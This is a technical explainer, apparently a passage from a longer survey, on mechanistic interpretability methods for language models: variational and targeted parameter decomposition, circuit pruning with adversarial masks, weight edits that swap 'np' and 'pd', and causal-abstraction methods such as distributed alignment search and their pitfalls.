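Both sums run over all subcomponents and all N token positions in the batch, and F_c is the total of gᵖ for subcomponent c over the batch. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, lowering g from 0.1 to 0 reduces gᵖ by only 0.01, while lowering it from 1 to 0.9 reduces gᵖ by 0.19. At p = 0.4, the reductions are 0.40 and 0.04. Late in training, the penalty therefore mostly removes small values and puts little pressure on subcomponents the model needs.

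The frequency loss discourages subcomponents from doing two unrelated jobs. The team saw some that did one job when their reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Suppose a subcomponent is fully important at 512 positions, half of them for each job. Splitting it in two leaves the importance loss unchanged, because 256 + 256 is still 512. But splitting lowers the frequency loss, because the total contribution falls from 512 × log₂ 513, or about 4,609, to 512 × log₂ 257, or about 4,099 (before division by N). The team chose this formula partly by trial and error, and says that it has no general measure of how simple a piece is.

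### Results on a small language model

The team used VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were in use, meaning that their average causal importance was above one millionth. At a typical token, 205 had a causal importance above zero.

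The network that predicts causal importance has roughly half a billion parameters, based on the dimensions given in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. That is about eight times as many as the model being decomposed.

The table shows how well the subcomponents predict text without the remainder. The last column gives the point in the original training run at which the model had the same loss. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so small differences in loss correspond to large amounts of compute.

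| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing all the subcomponents with g = 0 gives a loss 0.10 higher than removing random amounts of them, so together they still contribute something. VPD does not train on the case where they are all removed. The team says that training on it would give a nearly perfect score there, but would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation.

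The team found only one comparable figure, from work on GPT-4, where replacing one layer's activations with a sparse reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features recovered 10% of the compute. VPD's 8% to 27% is for a whole model, but the two models differ so much in size and training that the comparison means little.

The adversarial results are much worse. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave the same probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents makes the model far worse than one that guesses evenly.

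Some of this may be interference that the search exploits, and the team does not aim for complete robustness. They suggest a decomposition should withstand the removals researchers are likely to make, but they don't know how many steps of search that corresponds to. They also think much better robustness is possible.

### What single subcomponents do

Many subcomponents have a recognisable role, such as responding to newlines or to the word "it". Those in attention layers usually span several heads. In the second of the model's four layers, for example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing that query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing most of the other query subcomponents changed attention very little. Removing the interaction between the pair also greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head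 that had attended noticeably to them. A circuit made of whole heads would show this mechanism as several nodes.

The team also edited a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons, so that it wrote the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the team had picked a task that suited their method. Still, the edit had the effect one would expect from the subcomponent's apparent role.

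### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative is to train a transcoder, which replaces an MLP layer with many more units, only a few of them active at a time. Some transcoders write to one layer and others to several. A transcoder with more units available tends to split a general feature into narrower ones. The team trained VPD with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, and in each run between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. The number of active transcoder units, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the number available.

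The team then replaced all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than either type of transcoder did, whether the team counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP layer or total parameters in use.

However, VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train to reproduce the output of each layer, so the test favoured VPD. When the team trained and tested the methods on the same range of objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead. Its remaining advantage was that, unlike the transcoders, it did not overfit to its training objective.

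They also asked a language model to pick out the one passage in a set that did not activate a given part, which is easier when the part has a consistent meaning. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder units, as long as the team ignored causal importances below 0.1. The stronger argument for VPD is therefore that its subcomponents are made of the model's own weights, including those in attention layers.

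### From subcomponents to a circuit

A decomposition covers everything the model predicts, so finding the circuit for one behaviour takes another round of pruning. The team freezes the subcomponents and trains new causal importances for a single prompt. The target is now the loss on one correct token, again under random and adversarial masks. Whatever still has an importance above zero becomes a node. The edge from subcomponent c′ to subcomponent c gets the score

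attribution(c′ → c) = (∂a_c / ∂a_c′) · a_c′ · g_c′.

Here a is how strongly a subcomponent responds to its input. The slope leaves out routes through other subcomponents, so the score measures only direct effects. These scores show where information flows, but not how c combines its inputs, and they have the usual weaknesses of gradients.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table compares two circuits for this prediction, one pruned with random and adversarial masks and the other with only the causal importances as masks.

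| Pruning | Subcomponents | "her" with g as the mask | "her" with random masks | "her" with adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without it | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that the princess is female to the word "lost", through attention in the last layer. The other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun after it. These six are also the strongest paths in the larger circuit. On their own they make "her" very likely, but they do not suppress other pathways that would predict different words, so the probability of "her" collapses with adversarial masks. Pruning with random masks alone gave 14 subcomponents, which failed the adversarial test just as badly.

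The team believes that all 150 subcomponents probably play some role, since pruning would otherwise have removed them. But pruning may have kept some only because the adversary could do damage by removing them, even if that damage depends on a combination of removals that never occurs in normal use. The larger circuit isn't complete either, since the adversary lowered the probability to 0.443 in only four steps.

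In a second example, the model predicts ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547, and the adversarially pruned circuit has 158 subcomponents. Removing one of the circuit's MLP subcomponents from the full model lowered the probability to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model's predictions shifted towards other closing symbols, so it seemed to retain the information that something was open but not what.

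The team then removed the circuit's attention output subcomponents in the model's second layer, at the position of "v". Doing so lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015 in the full model. In the pruned circuit, the probability stayed near 1 when the causal importances served as masks, which suggested that these subcomponents did not matter. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

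## Splitting out only the weights that chosen inputs use

VPD can find the circuit for a single prompt, but only after it has decomposed the whole model. A researcher who cares about one kind of text therefore has to decompose everything else the model does too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that decomposing a model on a subset of its data might take much less compute. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey published a way to do this, called targeted parameter decomposition (tPD). The chosen inputs are called the target data. The simplest approach, running an ordinary decomposition on the target data alone, gives misleading pieces.

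### Why the target inputs are not enough

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried the simple approach on GPT-2 small by running SPD on just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. Three of them, in the first MLP block, were active only on parts of the athletes' names. Suppressing the directions of these three subcomponents in the original model made it much less likely to predict the right sport.

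Christensen and Smith warn that when the data use only a small part of a model, training can write new computation into the leftover subcomponents. The decomposition may then describe a smaller circuit that the original model doesn't contain. To discourage this, they sometimes replaced only some of the layers during training, so the new pieces had to work with the original weights.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also point out that on narrow data, the activations entering a weight matrix cover only a few of the directions they cover on ordinary text. Training can correct what a subcomponent does along those directions, because mistakes there change the output, but it doesn't constrain what the subcomponent does along the others.

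They show this with one of the toy networks from the previous section, which squeezes five features into two dimensions, passes them through a layer that changes nothing, and expands them back to five. Suppose the network spaces the five directions evenly around a circle. The first matrix then has these columns:

f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (0.31, 0.95), f3 = (−0.81, 0.59), f4 = (−0.81, −0.59), f5 = (0.31, −0.95).

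A full decomposition finds one subcomponent per feature in the first and last matrices, and two in the middle layer that are always active. In the first matrix, the subcomponent for feature 2 has input direction V = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and output direction U = (0.31, 0.95).

Now suppose we run the decomposition with feature 2 as the only input. A subcomponent with V = (3, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the same U works just as well, because the first input is always zero. But if we use this subcomponent to edit the network, it causes damage elsewhere. When only feature 1 is present, the hidden values should be (1, 0). Subtracting the subcomponent from the weights changes them to

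(1, 0) − 3 · (0.31, 0.95) = (0.07, −2.85).

The requirement that all the subcomponents add up to the original weights doesn't prevent this. Another subcomponent can read −3 from the first input and cancel the error in the sum. It has no effect on feature 2, so it never counts as active. When Vigouroux and Sharkey ran this test, they found many such unused subcomponents, with nonzero weights for every feature except the target.

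### Adding ordinary data

tPD trains on two streams of data, the target data and a sample of the model's ordinary training data. It keeps VPD's rank-1 subcomponents, the remainder Δ and their masks, m_c and m_Δ.

VPD trains Δ to be small, but in tPD it can hold most of the model. The two streams treat it differently:

- On target data, an adversary sets m_Δ anywhere from 0 to 1 and chooses how much to remove of each subcomponent with low causal importance. The model's output has to stay the same even with Δ gone, so the subcomponents must do all the work.
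- On ordinary data, m_Δ is always 1. Training removes random amounts of the subcomponents that it considers unimportant there, and again the output has to stay the same.

With m_Δ = 1, VPD's formula for the masked weights simplifies to

W′ = W − Σ (1 − m_c) U_c V_cᵀ.

So on ordinary data, the only change to the original matrix is the removal of subcomponents. If the faulty subcomponent above had a causal importance of zero on feature 1, removing it would cause the error we calculated. Training can avoid this error by raising the causal importance or by changing the unwanted 3 in V to 0. tPD penalises active subcomponents on both streams, so raising the causal importance adds a penalty, but changing V does not.

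The penalty also pushes mechanisms that only ordinary text uses into Δ, because they would add to the penalty as subcomponents but don't as part of Δ. Any mechanism that both streams use has to remain a subcomponent, since the model must work on the target data without Δ.

With feature 2 as the target, tPD finds one subcomponent in each matrix of the toy network. Those in the first and last matrices are close to the ones from the full decomposition. In the middle layer, tPD finds only the part that feature 2 passes through. With our evenly spaced directions, this part is the matrix

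| | From dimension 1 | From dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To dimension 1 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| To dimension 2 | 0.29 | 0.90 |

It sends (0.31, 0.95) to itself, as it should. It also sends feature 1's direction, (1, 0), to (0.10, 0.29), so removing the subcomponent would disturb feature 1 too. This overlap arises because the two features share the middle layer and their directions are not perpendicular, whereas the 3 in the faulty subcomponent was arbitrary.

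When the target is features 1, 2 and 3, their directions span the whole plane, and tPD recovers the complete middle layer.

In the compressed computation network, a full decomposition finds 100 mechanisms in the first matrix. With three of the inputs as the target, tPD found exactly the three mechanisms that handle them, and these did not activate on other inputs. Five subcomponents per matrix were enough, while the full decomposition needs at least 100. Training took about 500 steps instead of 2,500, although each tPD step processes both a target batch and an ordinary one.

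### Two prompts, decomposed twice

Nobody knows the right decomposition of a language model, so Vigouroux and Sharkey checked whether the results of different runs agreed. They used the four-layer model previously decomposed with VPD and targeted only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The model continues these with "np" and "pd", the usual abbreviations for the two Python libraries.

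Two runs from different random starts gave very similar subcomponents. The directions the subcomponents read from agreed especially well, while the directions they write to agreed slightly less in the query and key matrices.

Full decompositions of the same model agree less closely. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports an average similarity between VPD runs of 0.52 for reading directions and 0.48 for writing directions, where 1 is identical and untrained directions score about 0.13. But runs on two short prompts also have much less room to disagree than runs on the whole of the Pile. The VPD team doubts that a network has only one correct decomposition, so it is unsure how much these scores matter.

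Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed the model on each prompt separately and compared the results with the joint run on both prompts. Of the 77 subcomponents from the joint run, 69 had a strong match in at least one separate run. Of these, 18 matched only the numpy run, 19 only the pandas run, and 32 both. This is roughly what we would expect if the model uses some of the same parts for both prompts, such as those that recognise an import statement, and other parts for only one of them.

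Agreement between runs rules out the arbitrary directions that the simple approach finds, because those would differ from run to run, but all the runs could still share an error, such as leaving the same mechanism in Δ.

### A submodel for CSS

Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried a much broader target, CSS, the language that sets the fonts, colours and layout of web pages. They took CSS files from the Pile and deleted the comments so that the decomposition wouldn't include mechanisms for English. The CSS decomposition used about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full one. About 90 of the 1,638 were active at a typical token. Under adversarial masks, the divergence from the original model averaged 0.45, which is as good as or better than the full decomposition's, though CSS alone is an easier target than the whole Pile.

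They then ran the model with only these 1,638 subcomponents. Its KL divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried, where the model often repeated a single token, such as "the" in English text or "count" in Python.

So the subcomponents capture something specific to CSS, but a divergence of 0.6 is not a close match. With only two possible tokens, the divergence would be this large if the original model gave one token a probability of 90% and the submodel gave it 38%.

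Deleting all 1,638 subcomponents from the original model would affect more than CSS, because many of them are also used on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore shortlisted subcomponents that are often active on CSS but rarely on the Pile in general, and inspected them by hand. One helps to predict a hyphen after a CSS keyword, and another helps to predict units such as "px" after a number. A third is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, so it seems to depend on the surrounding language as well as the spaces. Removing any one of these three harmed predictions on CSS but did not change predictions on other languages.

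This selectivity partly results from how they made the shortlist. But they based the shortlist on when a subcomponent is active, whereas the test measured what happens without it. A subcomponent with arbitrary directions could therefore have made the shortlist and still failed the test.

### Editing the weights as a test

Such tests make sense because, as Goodfire argues in its explanation of VPD, if a decomposition has isolated a model's real mechanisms, its pieces should let us make clean, targeted changes. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this on a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small, again with the numpy and pandas prompts as the target. tPD found 248 subcomponents. Some mattered only for "np", some only for "pd" and some for both. A few of the shared ones also mattered on ordinary text, including some that are active at the start of every line.

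To erase the two abbreviations, they removed the subcomponents that mattered for only one of the prompts. The model could no longer complete either prompt correctly, while its divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. They also ran the simple approach on the same two prompts. Its subcomponents reproduced the right completions, but removing any of them badly damaged the model's output on ordinary text, as we would expect from the toy example.

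A harder test is to make the model import numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np". This should be possible by exchanging what two subcomponents write. For example, suppose the numpy subcomponent has a reading of 2 on its prompt and the pandas subcomponent has a reading of 4 on its own. The edit replaces

U_np V_npᵀ with (4/2) · U_pd V_npᵀ,

and does the reverse for pandas with a factor of 2/4. The factors make each writing direction as strong as it was before.

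Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of subcomponents in advance, one from the value matrix of a late attention layer and one from the MLP in the same block. They tried no other pairs. After the exchange, the model gave the swapped abbreviations on the bare prompts and inside ordinary code. The divergence stayed below 0.1 on most tokens of general text, even where the model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

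The exchange is better evidence than the erasure, because tPD trains the model to keep working when unneeded subcomponents are removed but never trains it on exchanged directions. The result therefore supports the claim that these subcomponents detect the library and write its abbreviation, or at least information that leads to it.

A successful edit doesn't always show where a model stores information. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested causal tracing, which locates a fact by corrupting the input and restoring activations one place at a time. The locations it found did not help predict which MLP layer was best to edit when replacing the fact with a new one. An edit optimised to produce a new answer can override the old one even if the edited layer never stored it.

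Fine-tuning can also make clean edits without any knowledge of the circuit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that, in the emoticon experiment described earlier, a small update fine-tuned on ten examples disturbed the nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed the dataset as a whole more.

Swapping "np" and "pd" is less open to this objection because it uses only directions that the decomposition had already found. But a subcomponent that passes the abbreviation along would respond to the edit much as one that stores it would. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe the attention pair as copying information from the library's name to the last token. They note that short, memorised sequences are easy targets, and that removing general knowledge would probably take more work.

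A failed edit can be equally hard to interpret. Some transformers run the same layers in repeated passes. In these models, *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) changed MLP weights that seemed important during particular passes, but the damage was no greater in those passes than in others. Any change to a weight affects every pass, so an edit can't isolate one step even if the researcher has identified that step correctly.

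### Pieces that merge

The joint run on the two import prompts found 77 subcomponents, but the same prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute much of this gap to merging. If two subcomponents in a matrix are always active together, and their readings never change on the target data, one subcomponent can replace both. For example, if the readings are always 2 and 3, the two subcomponents always add 2U₁ + 3U₂ to the matrix's output, and a single subcomponent can add the same sum.

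The count of 77 pieces is weak evidence that the model's own mechanism is small, because so little data almost guarantees a small count. The two prompts have three tokens each and both start with "import", so each matrix receives only five different activation vectors. Five rank-1 pieces are always enough to reproduce what a matrix does to five vectors, so 120 pieces are enough for the model's 24 matrices, whatever mechanisms the model uses.

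A merged subcomponent can still be useful for erasing a completion, but it doesn't show the separate steps that produce the completion. To separate two steps, the target data must include inputs that use one without the other. In our quote example, decomposing on double-quoted strings alone could merge the part that detects an open string with the part that identifies the type of quote. Adding single-quoted strings would favor keeping the two parts separate.

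### Queries and keys that drift

The lower agreement in the query and key matrices has a different cause. An attention head compares a query and a key only through their dot product. If both are (1, 0), the dot product is 1. If we rotate both to (0, 1), it is still 1, so a decomposition could use the rotated directions without changing the attention.

The adversary should catch this, because it can restore the original weights in one matrix but not the other. For example, an original query of (1, 0) and a rotated key of (0, 1) have a match of 0. But the disagreement between runs suggests that some drift remains, and Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that the same happens between the two matrices of an MLP block.

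One way to hold the directions in place is to train each matrix's pieces to reproduce that matrix's own output. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) do this in *Weights Read and Write Features* and also tie each piece to a feature of the model's activations. They tested the method on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. In Gemma-2-2B, a language model judge was shown five passages and had to pick the one that didn't belong to a piece. It was right 62% of the time with this method's pieces and 20% of the time with VPD's, which is the rate for guessing.

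However, the method has no loss that makes the pieces add up to the original weights, so they could be a good imitation of the matrix rather than actual parts of it. Matching a matrix's whole output also means reproducing interference from superposition that later layers may ignore, so VPD normally avoids training on that output.

### A second copy in the remainder

Parameter decomposition looks for the fewest pieces that reproduce the output. If a model does the same job in two ways, one may be enough, and tPD can leave the other in Δ. The adversary doesn't expose this, because adding or removing the second way makes almost no difference to the output while the first is in place.

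Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy network to show the problem. Its input is a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign, and it has to output the same number. It has two attention layers with one head each, and a final matrix that both layers depend on. During training, they removed each attention layer's contribution 40% of the time, but never both at once, so each layer had to learn to copy the number by itself.

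Suppose each layer adds 8 to the score of the right number, and the other 15 tokens in the vocabulary score 0. The probability of the right number is almost 100% with both layers, e⁸ / (e⁸ + 15), or 99.5%, with one layer, and 1/16, or about 6%, with neither. A decomposition that keeps only the first layer's copying mechanism therefore matches the output almost perfectly.

To look for missing copies, Vigouroux and Sharkey remove a subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from the circuit of active subcomponents. In our example, removing the first layer's mechanism from the full model raises the divergence by only about 0.005, because the second layer takes over. Removing it from the circuit, which has no second copy, raises the divergence by about 2.8. They flag a subcomponent if removing it raises the divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and more than 0.2 in the circuit.

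In the toy network, this test flagged many of the attention subcomponents, so the decomposition had missed their duplicates. The test works only when the hidden copy compensates almost completely and the subcomponent clearly matters in the circuit. Only a small fraction of subcomponents in the language models meet both conditions.

The test found no sign of missing copies for the numpy and pandas prompts in the 12-layer model. The erasure is stronger evidence, because a complete second copy in Δ would have kept supplying "np" and "pd" after the edit. For CSS, the test did flag some subcomponents, so deleting only the parts that tPD found might leave some of the model's knowledge of CSS intact.

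## Matching a hypothesised algorithm to the network's activations

The searches described so far find a set of parts, and someone then has to work out what those parts compute. Other methods start with a hypothesised algorithm and then look for the parts that implement it, an order Méloux and colleagues call "what-then-where".

### Swapping one intermediate result

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The researcher suspects that it stores S at some location L, such as a group of neurons in a middle layer, and tests this with an interchange intervention:

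1. Run the algorithm on a base input, (1, 2, 3). Its normal answer is 6.
2. Replace S with its value on a source input, (4, 5, 6), which is 9. The algorithm now returns 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the base input, but give L the activations it has on the source input.
4. Compare the two answers. If the hypothesis is right, the network also returns 12.

If L holds only a, the network returns 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If no later layer uses L, it still returns 6, even if a probe can decode a + b from L perfectly.

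An answer of 12 is still weak evidence that L holds a + b. Each number in this source is 3 larger than in the base, so swapping b + c or a + c would also give 12. The source (2, 4, 9) is more useful because the answer would be 9 if L holds a + b, 13 if it holds a + c and 14 if it holds b + c.

The full requirement covers every base input x and every source input x′:

N(x | L ← L(x′)) = A(x | S ← S(x′)),

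where N is the network's answer and A is the algorithm's. With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million pairs to check. If the equation holds for every intermediate quantity, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that changing a quantity in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory. Real networks rarely pass every swap, so researchers report the interchange accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two answers agree.

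### Training a rotation

A network may not keep each quantity in its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network with two neurons that computes "p and q". For inputs p and q of 0 or 1, the neurons hold

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 1. Replacing p with its source value should change the answer to "true". But swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still "false".

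The neurons hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true". The hypothesis was right, but p was not stored in a single neuron.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method in the same paper, finds the rotation by training. Let h(x) be the activations at a chosen layer and R an orthogonal matrix, which changes the axes without changing lengths or angles. Let m be a list of ones for the k coordinates that should hold the quantity and zeros for the others. The edited activations are

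h* = Rᵀ [ (1 − m) · R h(x) + m · R h(x′) ].

The network continues from h*, and training adjusts R to lower

loss = − Σ log P( A(x | S ← S(x′)) ), summed over pairs of inputs,

where P is the probability that the edited network gives to the algorithm's answer. The network and the algorithm stay fixed. The same objective can instead train the network's weights, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), to give a network a chosen internal structure.

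Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on small networks that receive four objects, w, x, y and z, and output whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" have the same truth value. For the hypothesis that the network computes the two equalities separately, a rotation in the first layer reached 100% interchange accuracy, while a search over groups of whole neurons reached only 60%. For the rival hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object, DAS stayed near 50%, the rate for guessing. These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs.

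Coordinates can score perfectly without storing the hypothesised variable itself. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found coordinates that behaved exactly like the relation "the first word implies the second". But a second rotation inside those coordinates separated them almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The score was still perfect because copying both words has the same effect on the answer as copying the relation between them. In the network with four objects, the same check scored 51%, so that network seems to store the equality itself.

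### A price range in Alpaca

DAS requires the researcher to choose k, the number of coordinates. For a layer with thousands of dimensions, trying every value would take far too long. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which also trains the boundaries of the block of coordinates. Coordinate i gets the mask value

mᵢ = sigmoid( (i − b₁)/β ) · sigmoid( (b₂ − i)/β ),

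where b₁ and b₂ are the boundaries and β is a temperature. With b₁ = 0, b₂ = 100 and β = 10, coordinate 50 has a mask of 0.99, coordinate 100 has 0.5 and coordinate 120 has 0.12. Training lowers β, so the edges become sharper, and the final test rounds every value to 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and the model should say "yes" only if the amount is in the range. Alpaca is right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone could not distinguish between them. The table gives the highest interchange accuracy for each, with an approximate baseline from random rotations.

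| Hypothesised quantity | Random rotation | Trained rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 50% | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 50% | 86% |
| The midpoint of the range | 60% | 70% |
| The range itself | 60% | 72% |

Suppose the range is 3 to 7 dollars and the amount is 2 dollars. If we swap in "above the lower limit" from another prompt, the first algorithm changes its answer to "yes", because 2 is also below 7. Alpaca usually changed its answer in the same way. A score can exceed the model's own 85% accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model in a state where it answers better.

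The two limit checks appear around layer 10, one or two tokens after the amount, and the model later copies them to the last token. Each takes up 5% to 10% of the layer's dimensions. A rotation trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 worked just as well on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered accuracy by at most a few points.

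Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a model of the same size with random weights. The search reached up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and fell to zero on the transfer tests. The results for Alpaca are therefore good evidence that it computes the two checks. They don't explain how it compares two prices, because the hypothesis treats each comparison as a single step. They also don't identify the heads that carry the result to the last token, so they describe only part of a circuit.

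### Training a mask on swaps

The outcome of a swap can also be the target for a mask. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, searched LLaMA-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, for the parts that retrieve a variable's value in simple arithmetic. Suppose the prompt sets x to 30 and y to 12 and asks for x + y, so the answer is 42. They made two demands of the parts they were looking for:

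- If those parts receive their activations from a prompt where x is 50, the answer should change to 62.
- If they receive their activations from a prompt that asks for x − y, the answer should stay at 42, because retrieving x does not depend on the operation.

Each training example consists of an original prompt, an alternate prompt and a target answer. The gates mix the two prompts' activations as in mask training on a single task, but the penalty favours swapping as few parts as possible. The method outputs the parts that are swapped at the end of training.

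| Mask | Answer follows the new value | Answer ignores the new operation |
|---|---|---|
| No parts swapped | 18% | 91% |
| Trained on the first demand only | 93% | 11% |
| Trained on both demands | 84% | 82% |

Each trained mask selected 10 of the model's 1,640 attention heads and MLP blocks, but the two selections were very different. With the first demand alone, all ten were MLP blocks, mostly in late layers. Davies and colleagues think these blocks write the finished answer. Copying the answer 62 satisfies the first demand, but copying the answer 18 from the subtraction prompt violates the second. With both demands, the mask selected nine heads, mostly in the middle of the model, and one MLP block.

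These ten parts also scored 84% and 91% on multiplication, which was not in the training data. This makes it more likely that they retrieve the value before the model does the arithmetic. But the training set had only 90 examples, the scores count only the first digit of the answer, and the mask covered only each part's output at the last token.

### A direction the network does not normally use

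*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a swap can produce the right answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose, in our quote example, one MLP neuron is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, but no later layer uses it. A second neuron is always 0, but a positive value would make the model close with a double quote. Neither neuron normally affects the choice of quote.

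DAS can combine them into the direction v = (0.71, 0.71). On a single-quoted string the neurons hold (−1, 0), which has a reading of −0.71 along v. On a double-quoted string they hold (1, 0), with a reading of 0.71. Swapping the reading gives

(−1, 0) + (0.71 + 0.71) · (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1).

The second neuron is now 1, and the model closes the single-quoted string with a double quote. The interchange accuracy would be perfect, even though the first neuron, which supplied the information, and the second, which produced the effect, are unconnected when the model runs normally.

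Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the name task and found such a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small. The direction seemed to encode the positions of the names, although Wang and colleagues' circuit analysis suggests that this layer contributes very little. An MLP layer has many more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so it always has many directions that no later layer reads. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect misleading directions in most MLP layers that lie between two parts of the network that share a feature.

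The same problem affects edits to weights. They show that swapping activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-1 edit to the weights, so an edit can also work by activating an unused pathway. This may explain why, as mentioned earlier, the place where a fact appears to be stored is a poor guide to where an edit will succeed.

Wu and others disputed the argument in a 2024 reply, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites among the counterarguments. One difficulty with the argument is that a genuine representation can look like an illusion if the prompts don't vary enough. Suppose one neuron stores the type of the opening quote, another stores the type of the closing quote, and the network reports an error if they differ. If every prompt is correct code, the neurons always hold (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Changing both by the same amount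 never affects the output, and their difference is always zero. The first neuron is then an equal mixture of an unread direction and an inactive one. This fits Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, even though the neuron does store the type of the opening quote.

Code with mismatched quotes would resolve this case, because the two neurons would then vary separately. Makelov and colleagues don't reject DAS altogether. They used it to find a direction for name position that further experiments on the name task supported, and they consider swaps in the residual stream less likely to mislead. High interchange accuracy for a direction inside an MLP layer needs support from other evidence, such as a test of whether the layer matters at all.

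### Maps that can fit almost anything

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any trained invertible map. A curved map could find quantities that a rotation misses, but Sutter and colleagues prove that an unrestricted map can match almost any network to any algorithm.

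The main assumptions of their proof are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that each layer has, for every possible answer, an activation that leads to it. The adding network shows roughly why these are enough. Suppose a layer only stores a, b and c, and the network never computes a + b. A map can still give each activation two labels, the sum a + b and a code for the whole input. For example, the base (1, 2, 3) gets the labels 3 and "1, 2, 3".

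Swapping in a sum of 9 gives the labels 9 and "1, 2, 3", a combination that no real input has, so the map can turn them back into any activation that makes the network answer 12. Doing this for every swap gives an interchange accuracy of 100%, but the map is then performing the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, using small invertible neural networks. On the task with four objects, rotations scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, as in Geiger and colleagues' experiments, but with nonlinear maps every layer scored almost perfectly for the equality hypotheses. A nonlinear map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

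The result was more extreme on the name task, which was tested on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The hypothesis was that the model determines which of two orders the names follow and uses this to choose the answer. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on models with random weights, and also fitted the hypothesis to trained models that were too small to learn the task. Rotations came close to 100% only late in the training of the 410-million-parameter model, once it could do the task.

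A rotation can choose directions but can't store a table of inputs and answers. Restricting the map to rotations therefore makes failure possible again, which makes a success more informative. But the restriction assumes that networks store quantities along straight lines, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some quantities in other ways. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

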